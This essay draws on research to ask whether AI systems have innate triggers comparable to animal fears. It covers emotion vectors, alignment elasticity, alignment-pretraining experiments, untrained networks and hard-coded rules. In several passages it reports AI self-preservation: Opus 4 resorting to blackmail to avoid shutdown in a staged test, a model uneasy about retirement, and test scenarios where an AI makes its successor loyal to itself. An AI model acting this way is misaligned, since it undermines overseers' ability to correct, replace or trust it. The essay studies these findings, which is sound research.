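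To see what post-training had changed, the researchers gave the same prompts to the pretrained network and the finished model and measured how active each vector was just before the reply began. The two sets of measurements correlated at r = 0.83 on neutral prompts and r = 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. The pretrained pattern therefore accounts for about 69 per cent of the variation on neutral prompts and 45 per cent on challenging ones (the squares of the correlations). Much of the pattern survives post-training, but less of it survives on the challenging prompts, where a trigger would matter most.

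The changes were much the same for both kinds of prompt (r = 0.90). In the finished model, activations were higher for brooding, reflective and gloomy, and lower for playful, exuberant and spiteful. This looks more like a shift in temperament than a set of new triggers. Sofroniew and colleagues used one set of vectors for both networks, assuming the vectors mean the same in each. If their meanings changed, part of the drop in correlation would come from the measurement.

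Work on openly available models points the same way, with exceptions. *Whether, Not Which (2026)* compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a Llama model and found that the pretrained version already detected emotions, and that tuning made it sort them more neatly. But in a Gemma model from Google, the pretrained version sorted them more neatly than the tuned one. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning (2026)* describes a comparison in which simple classifiers read emotions from a pretrained model and its fine-tuned variant about equally well, within a few percentage points. A network can represent fear without responding fearfully, though, so representations that survive tuning are weaker evidence than reactions that survive it.

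In its study, Anthropic used a prompt similar to the message about replacement, asking the model how it felt about the possibility that the company would retire it, as it had retired earlier models. The pretrained model answered that it had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision. The post-trained model answered that, if it has anything like continuous experience, there is "something unsettling about obsolescence". The vector for "docile" was highly active in both. The vector for "brooding" was highly active only after post-training, while activity in the vectors for "cheerful" and "self-confident" fell sharply.

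This is some evidence against the idea that pretraining supplies a ready-made fear of being switched off. It fits better with a pretrained network that has no settled role to defend. But the network may just have been imitating the stock disclaimers of earlier chatbots, which its reply resembles and which are common on the internet. The evidence also comes from a single prompt. And brooding is very different from defence, since a brooding model doesn't look for an escape the way a mouse under an expanding shadow does.

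Distress shows a similar pattern. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model (2026)* cites a study in which pretrained Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models were about equally prone to express distress, and instruction tuning made Gemma more prone to it. The similarity among the pretrained models is less impressive than it sounds, because the three developers' text collections, though different, presumably drew on much the same internet.

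### Do models spring back?

A disposition can also persist by returning after someone has trained it away. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this "elasticity" and reports that a little further training tends to move an aligned model, meaning one trained to behave as its developers intend, back towards its pretrained behaviour.

They first tested whether training a model back toward an earlier state is easier than training it forward to a later one. They fine-tuned pretrained models in three steps, saved a copy after each, and had every copy answer a set of prompts. Then they trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training backward gave the lower error in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

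In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on far fewer unsafe ones. The more safe examples a model had trained on, the faster its safety score fell at first, before the decline slowed and levelled off. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Scores also fell faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. They interpret the fast phase as the model rebounding and the slow phase as the model nearing its pretrained state.

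Their explanation treats a language model as a device for compressing text. A network with limited capacity fits large datasets at the expense of small ones, much as a government with a limited budget might favour a big city over a few villages. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and ΔKLᵢ is how much further a disturbance moves the model's output from that dataset. The force F is the same for every spring, so dataset size acts as the stiffness. If the pretraining text is ten thousand times larger than the alignment data, the same disturbance should worsen the fit to the alignment data ten thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining text. The derivation depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which Ji and colleagues list as its main weakness.

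The later training data in their second experiment were unsafe, so the models may just have learned what was in them. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, avoided this problem by using only harmless examples. They started with 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers and chose 3,000 at random, the 3,000 that would change the weights most, or 3,000 from the middle of that ranking. Before this training, attacks got a harmful reply out of one Qwen model 2.1 per cent of the time. Afterwards the figure was 12.7 per cent with the random examples, 18.4 with the highest-ranked and 5.8 with the middle-ranked. The highest-ranked examples also left the model's output closest to that of its pretrained version, though the differences were modest.

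The strong examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, which clash with the long replies that post-training encourages. None concerned safety. So a model can return towards its pretrained behaviour without anyone trying to make it do so, which supports Ji and colleagues' basic finding.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried the opposite direction. They trained pretrained models to give harmful answers and then continued with harmless data, and the bad behaviour collapsed within a few steps. The pull therefore leads back to the model's earlier behaviour, whether good or bad. It was also stronger when the first round of training had been monotonous. Models that had learned safety from a single refusal template lost it faster than models that had seen refusals in many styles, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety.

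Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning also leaves a lasting trace. They taught a model a behaviour, reversed it until the score was near its original level, and taught the behaviour again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the model relearned. So a suppressed alarm could return quickly even if it came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, on models of up to eight billion weights, and could not directly measure the forces in their theory.

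Elasticity differs from canalization in when the disturbance occurs. In Waddington's picture, the landscape is shaken while the ball is still rolling. These experiments change a model after pretraining, which is like pushing the ball partway uphill once it has come to rest and then letting go. Showing canalization would require varying pretraining itself and finding that the models still turn out alike. The spring formula pools all the data, so the largest share dominates regardless of the order in which the data arrive or how directly they bear on the behaviour.

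### Changing what the text says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied pretraining in this way. They trained four language models from scratch, with 6.9 billion weights each, on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third was trained on the ordinary text plus about one per cent of artificial documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, in which AI systems behave badly. The fourth was trained like the third, except that the AI systems in its artificial documents behave well.

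They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. On scenarios that matched the artificial documents, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, the filtered model 31 per cent, the model with bad examples 51 per cent and the model with good examples 9 per cent. On scenarios without matching documents, the figures were 40, 22, 40 and 6 per cent, in the same order.

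Random choice would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model's 45 may reflect near-random choice more than a preference for bad options, and the rise to 51 means little. The falls are much more informative, mainly because the effect of the good examples carried over to scenarios that the documents had not covered. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with good examples. These dispositions survive post-training, but they are not canalized with respect to text about AI, because changing one per cent of the text changed the outcome.

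Surprisingly, after post-training, the model with extra bad examples chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that a network with a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Their study had only one training run per condition, used simple two-way choices, and left out the reinforcement learning that large companies now rely on.

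In the same study, models trained on the good documents only at the very end of pretraining, and on about a tenth as many of them, did nearly as well after post-training as models trained on them throughout (15.2 against 13.2 per cent bad choices). That would be odd for a process like evolution, whose contribution has to come first.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached a different answer in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They had an AI system write short first-person comments, guided by a written list of values, and inserted them into about a tenth of the training documents. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only near the end. After the same post-training, the early model ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas, while the late model favoured learning and creativity, as did a model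 trained without the comments. The early model also made fewer risky choices than the late one, and the gap grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller pair of models to 19 in a larger pair.

Late comments were enough, though, to make a model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers. The comments helped less when post-training did not match their style. Minder and colleagues think that pretraining teaches a network to imitate many personas, and that post-training has to attach the intended one to the assistant.

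Tice and colleagues found a two-point advantage for early text, in models more than twice the size. If early text generally mattered more in bigger models, they should have found a large advantage. The material may explain the discrepancy, because their documents describe what AI systems do in particular situations, while the comments express general values in the assistant's own voice. Settling this would require using the same documents and questions in both designs.

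*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test for both. It uses an invented world of trading ships in which a model has to choose a crew for each voyage. After ordinary pretraining, one version of the model processed 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another processed the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two motives lead to the same choice. When the motives later led to different choices, the charter model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the profit model chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

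Next, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of those examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46 per cent of the time. The 164 short examples outweighed 190 million tokens, so volume did not decide the outcome. Defenders of the spring picture could reply that ordinary pretraining text, which is far larger still, may already favour the cheaper crew. That would explain why the charter motive weakened more than the profit motive, but not why the profit motive weakened at all.

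In conversation, the model that had abandoned the charter still explained and endorsed it as readily as before. When reinforcement learning replaced the examples, the charter model's advantage over a control model shrank from 34 percentage points to 8. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but then chose profit. So the model had kept its knowledge of the charter after its disposition changed, which sharpens Patel's objection. A model may retain what it has read better as something it can recite than as something that guides its choices.

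Other results are more favorable to early training. *It's Just a Small Weapon (2026)* calls it unclear whether such training survives reinforcement learning, but lists studies in which it did, including one where documents about a company's principles kept their effect. The invented shipping world may also be an unfair test, since nothing else in a model's pretraining supports the charter, while millions of documents of every kind support a fear of death. If Huang and colleagues are right that variety makes a disposition more stable, such a fear could last mainly because those documents are varied, rather than because it was learned early or from many tokens.

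### Instinct or culture?

Evolution kept the mouse's reaction to cats because mice without it left fewer young. Pretraining adjusts the weights to predict the next word, so a model learns a response because people often wrote it down, whether or not it ever helped anyone. Novels describe people who are terrified of vampires, and a model learns to continue those passages just as it learns to continue passages about snakes, even though vampires never threatened our ancestors. The reaction to snakes doesn't protect the model either, because snakes can't harm it.

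The emotion vectors differ from an animal's defences in a similar way. A mouse's defence circuit responds to danger to that mouse, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and any character in a story, so the fear vector becomes active when a user reports a burglar at the door. The vectors also track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting state like LeDoux's "global organismic state", which continues as long as the threat stays in view, though they allow that their method might have missed one.

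Natural selection still had some influence on the pretraining text, because people wrote it. If Öhman and Mineka are right, people evolved to learn to fear snakes more readily than electrical outlets. Stories, proverbs and accounts of nightmares would then contain more frightening snakes than modern life justifies, and a network trained on them would pick up the same imbalance. Information that selection built into human nervous systems would have reached the weights through the text, and on Shea's account this might even count as a remote kind of inherited information.

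But it matters how a fear is acquired. Cook and Mineka's laboratory monkeys also acquired a fear that may go back to natural selection, but they learned it socially, by watching another monkey panic. A network that learns fear from written accounts of frightened people is in a similar position, except that it has no inherited readiness to learn it. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly write that language models have no evolved circuitry for emotion and have instead learned "culturally and linguistically grounded concepts" of it.

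In a staged test in 2025, Anthropic's model Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to Dataconomy, the company said in May 2026 that the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company's researchers as saying that the model most likely learned the behaviour through science fiction.

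The main support for this is that the remedy worked. Anthropic reports that documents about its principles, together with stories about AI systems that behave admirably, improved the models even on tests that looked nothing like the stories. That shows stories can change the behaviour, but not that stories caused it. Tice and colleagues' filtered model is better evidence, since removing discussion of AI from the training text reduced bad choices. The filtered model still made them 31 per cent of the time, so text about AI is probably not the only source. Human characters who lie and scheme to save themselves could be another.

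*Story Imprinting (2026)* shows that a model can pick up a trigger and its response from fictional human characters. It fine-tuned models on short stories in which one person helps another, and in some of them the helper turned harmful after an insult. The resulting assistant gave sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but when the user became rude and proposed bypassing the breaker, it went along. No one had shown it an AI behaving this way. By LeDoux's table, the insult is clearly a learned trigger or something close to one.

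In other stories, the helper started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and the assistant learned to do this too. Cook and Mineka's monkeys never came to fear flowers, but the assistant learned a reaction about as arbitrary. Comparing how many stories it takes to teach the bee reaction with how many it takes to teach retaliation would show whether pretraining had made either one easier to learn.

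## Can a network's architecture or starting weights play the part of innateness?

Pretraining is still training, so a strict reader of LeDoux's table could say that a pretrained model has had plenty of prior exposure. Only the architecture and the starting weights are in place before any learning begins. A claim of innateness there could mean that the network's structure alone makes it respond to some stimulus, as a mouse responds to its first cat. It could also mean that the structure makes some associations easier to learn, as the monkeys learned to fear snakes more easily than flowers. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the other.

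### Face units in untrained networks

The best-known evidence for a response without learning comes from vision. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) used AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Its early layers are convolutional: each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and copies of the unit with the same weights take input from the other patches. The researchers set the weights at random and removed the final layers, which normally name the object. They then showed the network grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, and called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories.

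Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last remaining layer (about 0.6 per cent) passed this test. These units responded less to upside-down faces and much less to scrambled ones. They still responded more to faces than to other images when the researchers used new photographs.

Training the network on pictures without recognisable faces weakened the units' preference for faces, while training it on a collection with added faces sharpened the preference. Similarly, monkeys that grow up without seeing faces do not develop normal face areas.

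Random weights do not favour faces in particular. Baek and colleagues also found units that preferred one of 39 other categories, out of 1,000 they tried, including the gazania, a garden flower. Among the units they studied most closely, 772 preferred horns and 465 preferred faces. A category tended to get more units if its pictures produced similar responses in the network and differed clearly from other pictures. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* extends the search to monitors, beds and chairs, and nobody would infer from a unit that prefers beds that the network has an inborn concern with them.

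*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* describes an untrained network in which many units responded most to a particular number of items, and for a third of these that number was zero. Most of the preferred numbers were at one end of the range or the other. This suggests that the units' responses simply rise or fall as the picture gets fuller, without any counting.

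Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on the face units. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, examined 20 untrained networks with four architectures and found no units that met their threshold, which was far stricter than Baek's. Some units met a looser threshold, but their preferences did not consistently persist on new pictures. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found a similar problem with another architecture. Units selected with one set of pictures lost their preference on two other sets, while units in the final stage of trained networks kept theirs. So untrained networks probably contain weak preferences for faces, and these may depend on which pictures the experimenter chose.

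### Is a selective unit a trigger?

Even if Baek and colleagues are right about everything, their face-selective units are not innate triggers. A trigger activates a survival circuit, which then organises a response. A face raises the activation of a face-selective unit, but this doesn't lead to any response. To make the network detect faces, the researchers had to train a separate classifier on the units' responses to 40 faces and 40 other pictures, and that classifier would have learned to label faces as chairs just as readily. A mouse needs no training to avoid the smell of a cat.

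Untrained networks also do badly at recognising facial expressions. This matters because LeDoux's list of innate triggers for primates contains fearful and aggressive faces, not faces in general. In *Challenging the Classical View*, researchers added one trainable layer to an untrained network, trained that layer to name the expressions in photographs from two camera angles, and tested it on a third. It was right about 16 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

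The face units could still make learning easier. A classifier that used only the 465 face units detected faces nearly as well as one that used the whole layer, so a learner that needed to associate faces with something would already have a useful feature. But that feature would be equally useful whether food or a shock followed the face, unlike the biases of Garcia's rats and Cook and Mineka's monkeys, which favoured particular pairings such as taste with illness or snakes with fear.

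### Why every learner needs a bias

*Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, introduces inductive bias, the machine-learning counterpart of preparedness, with two examples from animal learning. Rats eat only a little of an unfamiliar food, and avoid it afterwards if they fall ill. The psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a machine delivered food at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Each pigeon began to repeat whatever it had been doing when the food arrived, such as turning its head. This made it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery, which strengthened the habit.

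The rats learned something true and the pigeons learned a superstition. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David attribute the difference to prior knowledge. The pigeons accepted any explanation for the food, while rats, as Garcia found, are choosy about what they connect with what. (The pigeons had a bias too, since they connected the food with their own movements and not with, say, the colour of the cage.)

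Every learner needs such a bias. Imagine sixteen objects that are red or blue, square or triangular, big or small, and striped or solid. Some are dangerous, and a learner has found out about ten of them. The other six could be dangerous or safe in 2⁶ = 64 ways, all of which fit what the learner has seen. The next object is dangerous in half of these and safe in the other half, so a learner that treats all 64 as equally likely can only guess. To do better, it has to favour some possibilities in advance, such as those where a simple rule like "red things are dangerous" holds.

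This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no learning method classifies unseen cases better than any other when averaged over every possible world. In *Rethinking supervised learning*, Hernandez-Garcia (2020) points out that the theorem has little effect in practice because every method people use already has biases. He adds that evolution also determines what an animal cannot learn, as anyone who has trained laboratory animals knows. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that strong prior assumptions make learning from examples easier but less flexible.

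### How many pairings does a bias save?

Suppose that a learner treats a cue as a threat once it is 90 per cent confident that the cue predicts harm. That confidence equals odds of 9, since odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose also that the learner multiplies its odds by 5 each time harm follows the cue.

If the learner starts with a probability of 0.1, its odds are 1/9, or about 0.11. One pairing raises them to 0.56, a second to 2.8 and a third to 13.9, which is past 9. In general, the number of pairings is the smallest whole number n for which

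prior odds × 5ⁿ ≥ 9

| Prior probability that the cue predicts harm | Factor needed to reach odds of 9 | Pairings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 3 (5³ = 125) |
| 0.001 | 8,991 | 6 (5⁶ = 15,625) |
| 0.000001 | about 9 million | 10 (5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 million) |

This calculation covers Seligman's whole continuum. A learner that starts above 0.9 needs no pairings, so the cue is an innate trigger for it. If a learner starts at exactly zero, its value stays at zero however many times it is multiplied by 5, and the learner never comes to fear the cue.

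Lowering the prior from 0.1 to one in a million, a factor of 100,000, requires only seven extra pairings. Such a bias therefore matters a great deal when examples are scarce or each one may be fatal, as with predators, but very little for a system that has processed thousands of relevant examples, as a language model usually has.

The prior also affects how long a fear lasts. Suppose two learners, with priors of 0.1 and 0.001, each get six pairings, and each later harmless encounter divides the odds by 5. The first learner's odds reach about 1,736 and take four harmless encounters to fall below 9. The second learner's odds reach about 16 and take only one. Öhman's group reported a similar difference between pictures of snakes and flowers.

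Real animals may not work this way, and the bias could also lie in how much each pairing counts. A learner with a prior of 0.001 that multiplies its odds by 25 with each pairing needs three pairings, the same number as the learner with the prior of 0.1. Counting pairings shows that a bias exists, but not which of these forms it takes.

### Architecture or starting weights?

In a neural network, the bias could come from the architecture or from the starting weights. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, tried to separate the two by training 430 networks. They compared four common architectures:

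- a multi-layer perceptron, which connects every unit in a layer to every unit in the next and assumes almost nothing about its input;
- a convolutional network, which assumes that nearby parts of an image belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears;
- an LSTM, which reads its input in order and keeps a running memory;
- a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which can relate any part of its input directly to any other.

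One task used sixteen objects like those above. The network saw 5, 10 or 15 labelled examples of a rule and then had to classify objects by it. Some networks started from random weights and took up to 200 training steps. Others started from weights found by meta-learning, in which a program gave a network thousands of different rules, let it take one training step on each, and adjusted the starting weights so that this step would work better next time.

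With five examples, the networks with random starting weights got between 64 and 73 per cent right after 200 steps, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects appeared as pictures or as strings of bits. The networks with learned starting weights got between 82 and 86 per cent right after one step. So the learned weights raised accuracy and removed most of the difference between architectures. Bencomo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a network with learned starting weights picked up new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with random weights needed about 20,000.

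The meta-learning method also learned how far and in which direction to move each weight, so the starting weights were not solely responsible for the results. Architecture still had some influence, since the architectures that did well from random weights usually benefited more from meta-learning. The learned bias was also narrow. In another task, which involved working out remainders after division, an LSTM that had practised on odd divisors had an average squared error of 0.12 on those and 0.87 on even ones. All the architectures failed badly on problems still further from the ones they had practised on.

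Starting weights are a better place than architecture to look for preparedness, because one architecture can have very different biases depending on its starting weights, and quite different architectures can share nearly the same bias. But meta-learned weights come from long practice, so anyone who counts that practice as the network's own learning will say its bias was learned.

### Faster learning with nothing to see at first

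Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, used a setup closer to biology, treating a network's starting weights as its genes. In each generation, they let every network learn a task briefly and then scored its performance. The best networks had offspring, which inherited the parent's starting weights with some random changes but not what the parent had learned.

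In one task, a network had to keep a pole balanced on a moving platform for up to 1,000 steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks averaged 5.3 steps before any learning, no better than the 6.9 steps that untrained networks averaged. But the evolved networks would push the platform in the same direction as fully trained networks more often than chance would predict.

The second task was to learn the attributes of various plants and animals. Error before learning stayed flat or rose over 4,000 generations, but the networks learned faster. An unevolved network needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach the target, while one from the last generation needed 148. Biologists call the underlying idea the Baldwin effect. If learning something quickly helps an animal survive, evolution will favour animals born ready to learn it.

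This closely resembles the laboratory monkeys' hidden readiness to fear snakes. A researcher who tested only for a response at birth would have concluded that 4,000 generations of evolution had no effect. However, the experiment has no control like Cook and Mineka's flowers. The networks became faster at learning the task they had evolved to learn, but only a test on a different task of similar difficulty could show whether they were prepared for this one or had become faster learners in general.

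### The genomic bottleneck

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated that the human genome is far too small to describe every synapse, the problem that Patel raised with Karpathy. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome's three billion letters hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, roughly 600,000 times less than the list would need. A worm with 302 neurons could fit its whole wiring diagram into its genome, but a mammal's genes must instead contain rules for wiring, such as which kinds of cell connect. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the "genomic bottleneck".

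He suspects that the bottleneck is useful, because whatever passes through it must be compact and so may apply to more situations. Many responses do get through. Young deer mice, for example, dig the burrows typical of their own species even when foster mothers of another species raise them. The limit may also help explain why so many innate triggers are simple. A rule about one molecule or an expanding dark disc is probably much shorter than a description of a cat or a hawk.

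Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built a version of this for neural networks. A full-sized network did the task, and a much smaller one served as its genome. Each unit in the full network had a label of ten binary digits. Given the labels of two units, the small network output the weight of the connection between them.

1. The full network started from random weights and trained briefly on the task.
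2. The small network trained to reproduce the full network's weights. It was too small to memorise them, so it had to find patterns.
3. The approximate weights that it produced became the starting weights of the next full network, and the cycle began again.

The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. After 500 cycles, a small network with 1,973 parameters (the "genome") could generate a full network with 636,010. Before any training of its own, the full network recognised 94 per cent of new digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 98 per cent for ordinary training. With a genome of only 613 parameters, it recognised 79 per cent.

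With colour photographs, the compressed network started at 76 per cent and then improved at the same rate as a random network that had reached that level. Midler and Pan Vazquez had found no head start but much faster learning. Shuvaev and colleagues trained their genome to reproduce a working network, while Midler and Pan Vazquez rewarded only what a network could do after learning. A system can therefore inherit a ready-made response without a readiness to learn, or the other way round.

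Inheriting a response can even slow learning. A network that started from the genome for digits learned to recognise clothes more slowly than a random network, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. But features from the early layers transferred well from photographs of animals and vehicles to pictures of house numbers. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) suggests that the method has more potential. Its networks, which grew from a compressed code, did as well as directly trained ones and coped better as tasks got harder.

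The experiment closest to a survival circuit used video games, including BeamRider, in which the player has to shoot down enemy ships. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a network of 3.3 million weights up to about 3,500-fold, and it still played almost perfectly from its first game. It handled enemy ships properly without having encountered one before, so it satisfies the definition in LeDoux's table as well as any machine in this section does.

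Earlier networks, however, had encountered many ships in training, and their trained weights went into the genome. This is Lamarckian inheritance, as if a mouse that had learned to fear a tone passed the fear to its young through its genes. Shuvaev and colleagues admit that it is biologically unrealistic, but argue that the overall effect is similar to Darwinian evolution. How the information got into the genome makes no difference to the new network. It would matter only if we counted the whole lineage as a single learner, which we don't do with mice.

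### Should engineers build more in?

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thinks that AI needs more innate structure. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. Marcus proposed ten things that a machine should start with, including representations of objects, an understanding of causality and a capacity to weigh costs against benefits. In a debate with Marcus, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that none of the ten had to be innate.

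Marcus's main example is DeepMind's family of game-playing programs. The programmers of AlphaGo Zero gave it the rules of the board game Go, a representation of the board and a procedure for searching through possible moves, although DeepMind wrote that it had mastered the game starting from a blank slate. They also chose convolutional layers, which suit Go because the same pattern of stones can appear anywhere on the board. An earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games had much less built in, and Marcus suspects that it would have failed at Go, though he had no results from such a test.

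In the paper that Marcus was criticising, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, beat earlier versions that had used human games and handcrafted features "by a large margin". Both sides have a point, because DeepMind removed human advice about how to play well but kept a description of the game itself. Since 2018, the evidence has favoured general learners. Language models that started from random weights have learned grammar, programming and a good deal of mathematics without most of the items on Marcus's list, in line with the trend that Long drew from Sutton's "bitter lesson". Marcus is right that people chose the models' architecture and training procedure, but those choices are much less specific than what he had in mind.

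His best argument concerns danger. A young ibex on a cliff is better off with some built-in caution than with a flexible mind that must learn the danger from falls. Zador similarly argues that if two species end up equally capable, the one that functions well at birth will outcompete the one that needs a month of learning, since more of its young survive the month. This is a good reason for animals to have innate triggers, but it applies weakly to a network in training, because a simulated agent that dies can start again and a language model can read about many falls without suffering any.

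Even Marcus does not ask for built-in fear. His own list of ten items leaves out danger. He cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's longer list of what humans may have evolved, which includes danger, fear and phobia, but he allows that some of Pinker's items might arise in a machine from more general abilities, such as weighing costs and benefits.

### Could today's architectures pick out a threat?

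The four architectures that Bencomo and colleagues compared contain assumptions about space, order and memory, but none about danger, food or anything else that a survival circuit deals with. Convolution, the most specific of these assumptions, even conflicts with one of the mouse's triggers. A dark expanding disc alarms a mouse when it appears overhead but not when it appears under the floor, whereas a convolutional layer processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

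Before training, a transformer language model represents each word or piece of a word by a list of random numbers, all drawn from the same distribution. A random network is therefore as likely to respond more strongly to "fire" than to "butter" as the reverse, so the architecture cannot favour either word. An untrained model might consistently treat long messages differently from short ones, or repeated words differently from varied ones, but it can't single out a threatening message by what it means.

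Images are different, because their structure is there before any learning. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that 20 untrained networks with different random weights shared some patterns of response to natural photographs. An expanding shadow is a simple shape, so some units in a random network might well respond most strongly to it, as others do to horns. But that response alone wouldn't make the network avoid the shadow.

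Engineers could put a specific response into the starting weights. In the simulated agents that hide from hawks, the method of Shuvaev and colleagues should produce later generations that hide from the first dark patch they ever see. Selecting for speed of learning, as Midler and Pan Vazquez did, might instead produce agents that ignore the first patch and hide after one or two strikes. Researchers could check both results in the lamp world, where only bright patches are dangerous. If the second group also learned to fear lamps after one or two strikes, evolution would have made them quick learners without preparing them for hawks.

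## Do hard-coded rules and fixed reward functions count?

Engineers can also write a response directly in code instead of training it into the weights. A warehouse robot might have the rule "if the bumper registers more than 50 newtons, cut power to the wheels". Training cannot change this rule, and it works the first time the robot hits something that hard, so it meets the condition in LeDoux's table that a trigger must work without prior exposure.

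A smoke alarm also meets that condition, but nobody would say it has a survival circuit. To be comparable to an innate trigger, a hard-coded rule also has to be part of the system that responds. It has to change many things about that system together, as danger does in an animal, not just produce one output. And learning has to be able to give other stimuli the same effect, as when a tone paired with a shock comes to trigger an animal's defensive responses.

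### Written reflexes and filters

The collision stop is clearly part of the robot, but it has only one effect. Programmers could write a response in which the robot also abandons its current job, drives slowly for the next ten minutes, turns its cameras towards the impact and calls an operator. That would be about as coordinated as many animal responses.

Learning is the harder requirement for a hard-coded rule to meet. The stopping rule takes its input only from the bumper, so a robot that runs into the same glass door every morning will stop against it every morning. Suppose a second program plans the robot's routes and loses a point whenever the stop engages. It will soon send the robot around the door. The door now affects the route because of its association with collisions, but the stop still responds only to the bumper. By contrast, when a mouse learns to fear a tone, the tone activates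 the mouse's defence circuit itself.

A company can also place a filter around a language model. This separate program checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks, for example, instructions for making a nerve agent. The filter is part of the product but not the network, which produces the same answer with or without it. The filter has one effect and changes only when engineers update it. Many filters are themselves trained neural networks, so they are hard-coded only relative to the model they surround. If a notice from the filter appears in the conversation, the model processes it like any other text and responds as its training has disposed it to.

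People sometimes describe written instructions as hard-coded too. A company might begin every conversation with a hidden prompt telling the assistant never to discuss a competitor's products, or publish a constitution that sets out how its models should behave. Neither is hard-coded in the sense that the collision stop is. A user may talk a model out of an instruction, but the collision stop cuts power to the robot's wheels whatever the user says. The prompt works only because post-training taught the model to follow such instructions, and the constitution works through training or through the model's processing of its text. A model can also repeat a written rule without being disposed to follow it, as the shipping model did when it quoted its charter word for word and then chose profit.

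### How a cue comes to stand for a reward

A reward function looks like a better candidate, because its purpose is to drive learning. Besides triggers, LeDoux lists innate reinforcers, such as food or shock, which strengthen or weaken behaviour without the animal having to learn that they matter. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) likewise compare the rewards of reinforcement learning to an animal's primary rewards, which evolution hard-wired because they mattered for reproduction. Whatever predicts a primary reward can then become rewarding too.

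This happens through a value estimate, the agent's running estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. Take the simulated agent that loses ten points when something strikes it from above, and suppose that each strike follows a growing shadow, which itself follows a bird's call. All the estimates start at zero. After each step, the agent updates its estimate for the situation it has just left:

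new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate, α, determines how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount, γ, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the estimates change like this:

| After encounter | Estimate for the call | Estimate for the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | −2.25 | −7.5 |
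| 3 | −4.5 | −8.75 |
| Very many | −9 | −10 |

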